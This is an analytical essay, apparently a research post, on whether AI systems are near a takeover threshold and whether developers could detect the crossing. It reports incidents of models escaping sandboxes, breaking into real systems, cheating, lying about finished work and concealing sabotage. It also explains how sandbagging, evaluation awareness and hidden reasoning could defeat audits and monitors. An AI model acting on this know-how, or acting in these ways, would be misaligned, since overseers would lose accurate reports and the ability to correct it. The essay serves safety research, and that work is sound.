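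The time-horizon tasks are mostly programming problems with answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published for METR in November 2026, gives newer results and adds much longer, more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

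Companies' records of real work show a similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run and serve OpenAI's models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap is growing. A rapid rise in programming scores may exaggerate how close a takeover is if it would depend mostly on judgement, but the scores are more relevant if breaking into computers would be enough.

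### Mythos and the pace at Anthropic

Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it depends less on any one kind of task. Anthropic has its own version. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines how far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was and whether the jump might be temporary or inflated. Mythos appears to belong to a new tier of larger models, and Anthropic may have used more computing power on it than usual. Anthropic might also have optimised more heavily for its own benchmarks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus cites a graph of Naam's in which Mythos is not far off the trend on Epoch's broader index.

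The analysis puts the computing power used to train Mythos at about 10²⁷ operations, a guess based on Anthropic's overall supply. That would roughly match Epoch AI's long-run trend for training, but could still be unusually high for Anthropic. The analysis found no reliable estimates for recent models that would settle the question.

In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on its index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and thought the use of AI in research probably accounted for most of it by October 2026. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next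 year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A jump, an acceleration or both can fit the same data points. Mowshowitz says that people who looked only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. The difference matters for the next few models because a one-off increase in model size would leave progress at its old speed afterwards, while AI that helps build better AI could keep speeding it up.

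People remain central to research at OpenAI, even though the company's agents are improving quickly. The agents' success rate on tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. But Naam points out that the length of task they could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

According to the findings Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic likewise told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Any steps that still need people limit how fast research can go. An AI that learned to do the last of these steps might therefore speed up research abruptly, even if its skills had grown gradually.

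### Gaps between releases

Even if AI capabilities improve smoothly, people encounter them in jumps, because developers release one model at a time. Suppose a takeover plan has 50 steps, and each new model halves the error rate per step. Four models with error rates of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% would have a 0.5%, 8%, 28% and 53% chance of completing the plan. People could not learn from a model with a chance between 30% and 50%, because none would be released. The last release would raise the chance of success the most, by 25 percentage points, even though it would lower the error rate the least, by 1.25 points.

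METR's estimates contain such a gap, with no model in the table between 6.4 and 12 hours. The intervals around the estimates are wide enough that some models may belong there, but a dangerous ability that appeared at 8 hours could have arrived with no model on record just above that level. A range of abilities is certain to include a model only if it is wider than the step between releases. When horizons double every 131 days, releasing a model every 131 days doubles the horizon each time, and releasing one every 262 days quadruples it. A developer who released models less often out of caution, but kept improving them in private, would therefore give the public bigger jumps in ability.

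Developers can see smaller steps than the public can, because they can save a model partway through training and test each saved version, or checkpoint. dprkay infers from the dates of two unreleased models in METR's data that they were other checkpoints of models Anthropic had published. Each differed from the published version by less than two points on the index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Testing checkpoints could reveal an ability soon after it appeared, though an unfinished model may not behave like a finished one of the same strength.

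Release dates alone can also make the danger seem to start later than it does. A company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, and with far more computing power than customers can afford. If the model's first chance to cause irrecoverable harm comes inside the company, the critical try begins before release.

### Progress relative to the defences

An AI's chance of taking over depends on the world's defences as well as its own abilities, so a curve of its abilities alone cannot locate the threshold. In chess, for example, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%, an equal player 50%, and a player rated 400 points above about 91%. The same gain of 100 points a year would take a player from 9% to 91% in eight years against an opponent whose rating did not change, but leave them at 9% against one who improved just as fast.

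AI can improve the defences too, but a delay in adopting new models matters more when progress is faster. Suppose an attacker uses the newest model and a defender uses one that is a year old. If time horizons double every seven months, the attacker's model has a time horizon about 3.3 times as long as the defender's. If they double every 131 days, it is about seven times as long. Defenders who are just as prompt as before could therefore fall further behind even if progress speeds up without any jump.

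## What tests of current systems show

Testers have measured some of the abilities a takeover would need and counted how often models break rules, but nobody has measured an AI's chance of taking over. A low rate of misbehaviour doesn't show that a system is below the critical threshold. One escape from a sandbox is enough to show that a model can escape, but a model with no escapes on record may not have tried.

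### Copying and surviving

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's own weights, running them on other machines, acquiring the money or computing power to keep going, and preventing people from regaining control of those machines. The institute tested these abilities with 20 groups of tasks in a sandbox, using simulated cloud providers and payment companies where it could.

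The seven leading models tested did well on steps with a clearly defined interface, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, renting suitably sized machines and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they all failed the kind of identity check banks use, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted.

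A model got credit if any one of ten attempts succeeded, so it could score above 50% with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt, if the attempts are independent. Ten attempts may be realistic for opening an account, since a rejected application has few consequences. They are much less realistic for stealing weights from a guarded server, where the first failure may alert the people guarding it.

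According to the AI Security Institute, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but passing them all doesn't show that it can, because it might still fail to put them together. The results therefore supported the argument that the models of early 2025 were unable to replicate on their own. To some extent, the results also reflected the models' tendency to refuse, because some refused tasks after noticing that the environment was simulated.

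*SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, gave eight models tasks in a controlled command-line environment. The models succeeded in 26 of 40 model-task pairings (65%). This is evidence about whether a model can make a working copy of itself, but much weaker evidence about whether the copy could survive if companies and governments wanted to remove it.

More recent evidence suggests that an escaped model would still find it hard to earn a living. In a video on METR's research, Robert Wiblin (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. OpenAI's former threshold for autonomy included being able to survive "profitably", and on this evidence Opus 4.7 was well short of it. In another experiment Wiblin describes, an AI running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat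 covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. But an escaped model that couldn't pay for computers might be able to break into them, and AI models have improved much faster at hacking than at running shops.

### Rogue deployments inside four companies

An AI can also escape its developer's control without leaving the developer's computers. METR studied this possibility in early 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether such attempts could succeed given the companies' safeguards.

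According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

METR judged agents' ability using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also looked at the work agents were already doing for the companies. Where progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, they rebuilt complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth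 and anticipating what an opponent would do.

This mixture explains why agents could start a rogue deployment but not sustain a large one. According to Wiblin, they could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they were working for could use, set up machines to run agents, and avoid that employee's casual notice. This unmonitored computing power was enough to run about one copy of a leading model. Spreading further would have required a long series of correct decisions, and the agents made obvious mistakes. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude, estimated that a model doing anything substantial would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

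One copy is far fewer than the several hundred million in Karnofsky's calculation, so the finding is good evidence that no agent METR studied had a unilateral DSA through a rogue deployment. It also counts against the idea that agents at several companies could have won by rebelling separately in the same week. Each company has its own computers and investigators, so the companies could shut down four small deployments at the same time.

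The result is less directly relevant to self-exfiltration, because agents running on a company's own computers don't have to take the weights anywhere. Wiblin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, which limited a model's opportunity to steal them because it would have had to persuade someone else.

The study's implications for irreversible sabotage are less clear. Rein thought a rogue model might plant some flaws before anyone caught it, but that people would later find and undo most of them. A flaw they missed could matter a great deal if it affected the training of the next model. METR's upper limit concerns how large and durable a deployment could be, and one well-placed act of sabotage might not require a large or durable deployment. The agents' poor judgement makes such an act less likely to work, but it doesn't set a comparable limit.

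METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. METR put little weight on benchmarks of propensity or on staged demonstrations of misalignment. Overall, it found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the quality of the monitoring varied.

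Wiblin reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one very difficult programming task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the model before it. In another case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular model, but the account for it had no credit left, so it found a free model online and used that instead.

These examples show how ordinary work can give a model a motive to take extra resources without any plan to seize power, but they don't measure how large a rogue deployment the same models could run. The 80% figure comes from a task chosen for its difficulty, and models cheat far less on easier work.

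### Anthropic's rating and METR's reviews

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an internal system it called Model 2. Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

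Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

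The incidents are strong evidence of ability, since the models got into real systems, but weaker evidence of bad aims, because the models had been told that the targets were simulated. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, but this figure mostly reflects how often a mistake put real systems within reach. It doesn't measure how often Claude would break into a system it knew was real, or how much damage it could do if it tried. All the affected organisations survived, so the incidents fit the gradualist picture of failures that people can learn from, although the January case went unnoticed for months.

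Anthropic based its case for a low rating on its models' abilities, their tendencies, and its safeguards. It thought its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It expected little harm from the misalignment it knew of, and thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, undiscovered misalignment across all situations. It also argued that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, but were only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from undiscovered, pervasive misalignment.

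METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said their best guess was that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

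The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the publication process. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

How much the risk grows as models become more capable depends on which part of the argument keeps it low now. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance of being misaligned in the relevant way, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if both are true. The risk is then 0.5%. If the next model is certain to be capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 10%. Someone who trusted the alignment evidence more, and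 put the chance of misalignment at 0.1%, would calculate a rise to only 0.05%. METR's agreement with Anthropic therefore mostly concerns the models of July 2026 and applies poorly to more capable ones. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

Anthropic's other threshold for loss of control, automated research, looks much closer to being met. METR (2026) found that the argument in the February version of this part of the risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review based on much greater access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz,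 writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. By November, Anthropic had also said in its stock market filing that it had met its research threshold.

In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as well below the level of its human researchers. That can be true even if the threshold has been crossed, because an AI can be a worse researcher than the people it assists and still help them work twice as fast.

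### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Three outside groups, METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping, and Anthropic counted how often it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

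Later in November, Anthropic published a related test called Siren, in which models had routine tasks and could find forbidden resources that would help. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports how often models misused the resources, rather than how often they tried to reach them.

| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Misuse in Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
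| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

Both columns of the table measure tendency, and both fall steeply. Over the same period the models became better at the skills an escape would draw on, so the falling rates don't show that their abilities were getting weaker. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities there.

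The 3.1% is more than 50 scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 used something from outside the sandbox, so it can do this, at least when the sandbox is weak. In Siren, models tried to go beyond the environment less often when a few sentences of instructions explicitly stated its rules. The instructions changed the models' tendency to try this without changing their skills.

The fall in the rates is good news about alignment if it reflects how the model behaves outside tests. Exame notes that the Siren rates don't estimate how often misuse happens in everyday work, and Anthropic says its predictions are harder to make because Mythos 5.2 voices more suspicion of being tested than Anthropic's other recent models do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the low rating for misalignment but disputes Anthropic's judgement about automated research. The two views are compatible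 because the first is about what the model is likely to do and the second is about how much it helps build its successors faster.

### How near each threshold is

The definitions of "critical" give quite different answers when applied to the same evidence.

| Threshold | Most relevant evidence | Position of the models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration and independent survival | RepliBench, *SOCK* and the money-making test | Able to do many of the steps in 2025; poor at earning money in 2026 |
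| Evading oversight | METR's study of four companies | Able to start something small, unable to protect something large |
| Automated research | METR's November review and Anthropic's filing | Probably past the company's warning level |
| Decisive strategic advantage | METR's limit on rogue deployments | Apparently far below, for the models of early 2026 |
| Irrecoverable failure | Anthropic's risk report and METR's October review | Probably below, mainly because of limited ability |
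| Society's dependence on AI | None of these tests | Unmeasured |

Evidence about takeover is inferred from abilities that current systems lack. An AI that can't keep a sizeable deployment running against one determined company is unlikely to defeat every government. This inference is convincing for plans that need many copies of the AI, but Yudkowsky's examples include systems that would need few, such as one that controls people through conversation. METR's findings suggest that such a system is also far off, because it would have to be excellent at strategy and at predicting its opponents, which were among the agents' weakest skills. It is harder to judge how far current systems are from Carlsmith's broader "global vulnerability" without a figure for a "substantial" chance of success.

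Tests of biological knowledge are more directly relevant to irreversible harm. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Helping to make a known weapon could contribute to a terrible disaster from which humanity would recover, so this ability is closer to Sotala's major strategic advantage than to the critical threshold. Both judgements are about helping a human attacker. A model acting alone would need somebody to do the laboratory work, as in Yudkowsky's story about the proteins.

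The gradual or accumulative threshold is a property of society, so no test of a model can locate it. METR has observed that agents already do significant engineering work at AI companies, but this doesn't show that the companies depend on them. To measure dependence, researchers would have to find out whether a company could still do the work after withdrawing its agents, and how long that would take.

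The strongest upper limit in the table is one of the oldest. METR said more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. According to Wiblin, METR planned to repeat the study later in 2026 with any company willing to take part.

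## Whether the crossing can be detected in advance

METR's limit on rogue deployments can't show whether the next model is safe to rely on. A developer that wants to stay below the critical threshold has to check each new model before it gets a real chance to do harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will at first do this with inability arguments, which rest on what a system can't do.

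### The inability argument

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) breaks the argument into four steps. Developers map the abilities that a catastrophe would require and how these depend on one another, design tasks that measure them, estimate how likely the model is to succeed at each task, and combine the results into an overall estimate. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests including easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can't break into a poorly defended practice network, even after training on examples of how people do it, it very probably can't break into a well-defended real one.

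Developers can make this argument without knowing the model's aims, which is useful because nobody can reliably determine them. But they have to be confident that they have identified every route to disaster and that the tasks resemble real conditions. They also need good elicitation, meaning tests that draw out close to the model's best performance.

A failed test is hard to interpret because the model might have failed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Developers can sometimes rule this out by showing that the model isn't capable of sandbagging. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* points out that this argument doesn't work when the test measures the skills that sandbagging requires. Suppose a model does badly on a test of whether it can recognise evaluations and plan around them. If the developer concludes that the model lacks those skills, and trusts the result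 because a model without them couldn't have faked it, the reasoning is circular.

Developers can make it harder for a model to hide its abilities in a test by first training it on examples of excellent performance on the same kind of task. This only works if the model can't resist the training and the examples are good enough. If a model solves physics problems best by simulation but all the examples use algebra, training may lead it to give up the better method, and the test will then understate its ability. Long tasks are also harder to test this way because the model's own earlier steps can lead it into situations that the examples don't cover.

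Another approach is to start with a model too weak to deceive anyone and test its successors at small, regular steps in capability. Developers would hope to notice the skills behind sandbagging while models were still bad at them. The plan could fail if capability jumped suddenly from one model to the next.

Even a sound inability argument stops holding once models become capable enough. *Safety Cases* rates such arguments as potentially strong but expects them to scale poorly, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks could probably also, for example, replicate profitably on the internet. The developer would then have to argue that its controls would stop the model, or that the model wouldn't try. If the harm would be irrecoverable and the controls wouldn't stop the model, people are relying on the model's motives, and a critical try has begun. METR agreed with Anthropic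 that its July models posed low risk mainly because the models had limited ability, so developers may need a different argument fairly soon.

### Greenblatt's two levels

Sandbagging hides a model's capabilities, whereas the schemers in Greenblatt's 2025 example hide their goals. They do so reliably above capability level X, but can take over only at a much higher level Y.

Suppose a developer builds a model at every tenth point on a capability scale, and every one of them is a schemer. If X is 35 and Y is 75, testers can catch the models at 10, 20 and 30. The models from 40 to 80 all look aligned, but only the one at 80 can take over. Whatever the testers learned from the model at 30 has to work on one that is 50 points stronger. They may also have wrongly credited their latest safety training when the scheming seemed to stop at 40.

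The problem is smaller if X is close to Y. With X at 72, testers can catch the model at 70 scheming and study it. That model is only one step weaker than the first that could take over, so their methods have to work on a model only slightly more capable. But the first model that can hide reliably is also the first that can take over, so the developer can't discover that its audits have stopped working while its models are still too weak to do so.

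If X is above Y, say at 95, people can catch every schemer before it is strong enough to take over, and a clean audit at 70 is good evidence of alignment. The models at 80 and 90 are still dangerous. Testers could detect their aims, but would have to do so before the models got out, because a model that can already take over has little need to hide once it is free.

Nobody has measured X or Y. Better auditing tools raise X, and stronger defences raise Y. Raising Y alone gives people more time, but their methods then have to work on a wider range of schemers they can't see.

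Aims may be easier to hide than abilities. Training can push a model to do its best on a programming problem, but it's hard to see what would push a schemer to reveal what it would do if it had a real chance of taking over. So between X and Y, testers might still be able to measure how strong the models are and stop before Y, even though they couldn't tell which models were schemers. They would lose that option if models learned to sandbag reliably before Y.

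Redwood Research suggests measuring the skills a model would need to fool an audit, such as noticing that one is under way, and using the results to decide how much to trust the audit. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and their audit never accuses an honest model. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the audit catches 90% of schemers, but only to about 18% if it catches 10%. However, a model that is good at fooling audits might also hide those skills when they are measured.

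### Weak elicitation and sandbagging

Weak elicitation can make a model look less able than it is, even when it is trying its best. In the tests it used to track models' hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed only 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). It allowed up to 100 million in other experiments (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The lower limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do, and recent models benefit most from a larger allowance. A developer that corrected every score by the same factor would therefore tend to underestimate its newest model, the one it most needs to judge.

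Testing too few times can also hide an ability. A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that network before. At that success rate, a tester who tried once would have a 70% chance of seeing a failure, and one who tried three times would have a 34% chance of seeing only failures.

Users may also find better ways to run a model after its release. For instance, existing language models became much more capable when prompted to reason step by step in writing. *Safety Cases* predicts that testers will miss the best technique for most tasks, so testers need to leave a margin for later discoveries.

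The evidence on sandbagging shows more about what models can do than about what they tend to do. AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), by the law firm CMS, notes that AISI found models could sometimes underperform strategically when testers prompted them to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. This is fairly good evidence that clumsy sandbagging was rare in those models, but weaker evidence about skilled sandbagging, which testers would be less likely to notice.

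AISI has also tested whether models conceal sabotage. It gave them a history in which they had already reasoned about sabotaging their work, then compared their later reasoning with what they told the user. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its account of the work, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why. The test shows that a model can continue a deception someone else started for it, but not how often it would start one itself. The testers also had the advantage of reading the model's reasoning.

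### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that in AISI's December 2026 findings on monitoring, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, since a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. But there were very few runs in which the model didn't raise the question, so there is very little to compare the others with.

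Anthropic's own measure is more closely related to behaviour. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant it was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much better or worse this awareness made the model behave, if it had any effect. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an earlier figure for Mythos Preview, which privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts. That figure counts something different from the audit scores,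 so together they don't form a trend.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6–23.5% of the real cases.

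The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised its success rate, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, and six models are a small sample. Still, the results suggest that developers can't correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming models behave worse in real use.

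*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which a model cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the effect people usually fear. The experiment used a task on which models often cheat and added a line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. This was one artificial task, and peralice calls the research very tentative. If the effect is more general, some of the fall in rule-breaking between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 may reflect better recognition of tests.

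Models can also be wrong about being in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs of an AISI hacking exercise with internet access, affecting real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspects a test.

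More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits. According to Infobae, OpenAI gave agents a lot of computing power to search for failures, and they found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. These audits can find problems that a fixed test misses, though a search that finds nothing still has the weakness that Greenblatt describes.

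### Safety margins

Developers can allow for some of these errors by stopping well before the danger level. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI could take over once it can do tasks that take people 100 hours. Suppose also that this task length doubles every four months, that the developer tests every three months, and that weak elicitation makes the tests show only half of a model's real ability. Between two tests, ability grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68. The tests also hide a factor of two, so the developer has to stop when they show

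100 ÷ (1.68 × 2) ≈ 30 hours.

A model that scores 30 hours can actually do tasks that take about 60 hours, and three months later the developer's models could do 100-hour tasks. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| None | 30 hours |
| Tests every month | 42 hours |
| Ability doubles every two months | 18 hours |
| Tests show only a quarter of real ability | 15 hours |
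| Developer takes a month to act on a result | 25 hours |

In the original example, a developer that keeps the margin by stopping at a score of 30 hours instead of 100 gives up seven months of progress. Weak elicitation accounts for four of those months, and the gap between tests accounts for three. Better elicitation therefore has commercial value, because it lets a developer go further at the same level of risk.

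The developer also has to know how fast ability is growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' performance on hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, but by May 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. With the other assumptions unchanged, that revision would lower the stopping point from about 39 hours to 32. Measurement error matters even more. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, well below 30, but the confidence interval extended past 60. A cautious developer would compare the upper end of the interval with its stopping point, and so would already have stopped.

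The calculation fails if models sandbag, because it assumes that the tests understate ability by a known amount. A model capable of 100-hour tasks could choose to score 30 hours, 10 or 2. A wider margin helps against unintentional underperformance and clumsy sandbagging, but no fixed margin is enough against a model that can score as low as it chooses. The 100-hour threshold may also be wrong, because nobody knows what length of task, if any, corresponds to the ability to take over. If the real threshold is lower, even a large margin may be too small.

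### Trends, component skills and incidents

Developers can check test results against the trend across models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends watching how scores on dangerous tasks change with scale for signs of sandbagging. Suppose three successive models score 20, 30 and 40 on such a test and the fourth scores 33, although it is better than the third at everything else. The developer would have good reason to investigate. But a model that sandbagged only slightly could score 44 instead of its true 50, which would look like a slight slowdown. The comparison also works best when the models differ only in size or computing power, and in practice developers change many things at once. If earlier models had sandbagged too, the trend itself would be too low and the comparison would not help.

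Testing component skills can reveal an ability before the whole of it appears. Suppose a harmful task has five independent steps, and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time. It will complete the whole task only about 8% of the time, so ten attempts have about a 45% chance of all failing. Ten attempts at each step would give about six successes per step, so testers would know that the model was getting close. RepliBench could be informative about self-replication in this way before any model could manage it. But component tests miss any route to the goal that the testers didn't think of.

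Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests, and they can show that separate skills work together. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which reproduces lectures Christiano gave in November, Christiano argues that the Hugging Face break-in unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. He says the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Both differences concern the agents' goals. If Christiano is right, the incident is a warning about ability even though the agents didn't attempt a takeover, but it doesn't show how such an attempt would have fared against defenders who knew about it.

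People also have to notice an incident before they can learn from it. In Anthropic's wider search for break-ins, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an automated first pass. The search found the four known cases again, so it works at least for incidents like them. But if models come to share a motive for hiding something, a developer that uses one Claude model to check others could miss what they hide. Incidents are also a biased sample of misaligned models, because an impatient AI may act early and give a warning shot, while a patient one stays quiet.

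### Reading a model's internal activity

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning depend on the model to write down the thoughts that matter. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) distinguishes reasoning that a monitor can easily see, reasoning that the model disguises in its text, and reasoning that it does without writing anything. The paper concluded that nobody could yet make a convincing case for monitoring a model that can reason without writing anything. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

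Interpretability research tries to get around this by studying a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the original information.

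During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but hadn't said so. Other methods supported the finding. Agents with the tool also did better than agents without it on a benchmark where they investigate a deliberately misaligned model. A tool like this could help remove the circularity in the inability argument. If a model failed a test and its activations showed that it was holding back, testers wouldn't have to treat the failure as evidence of inability.

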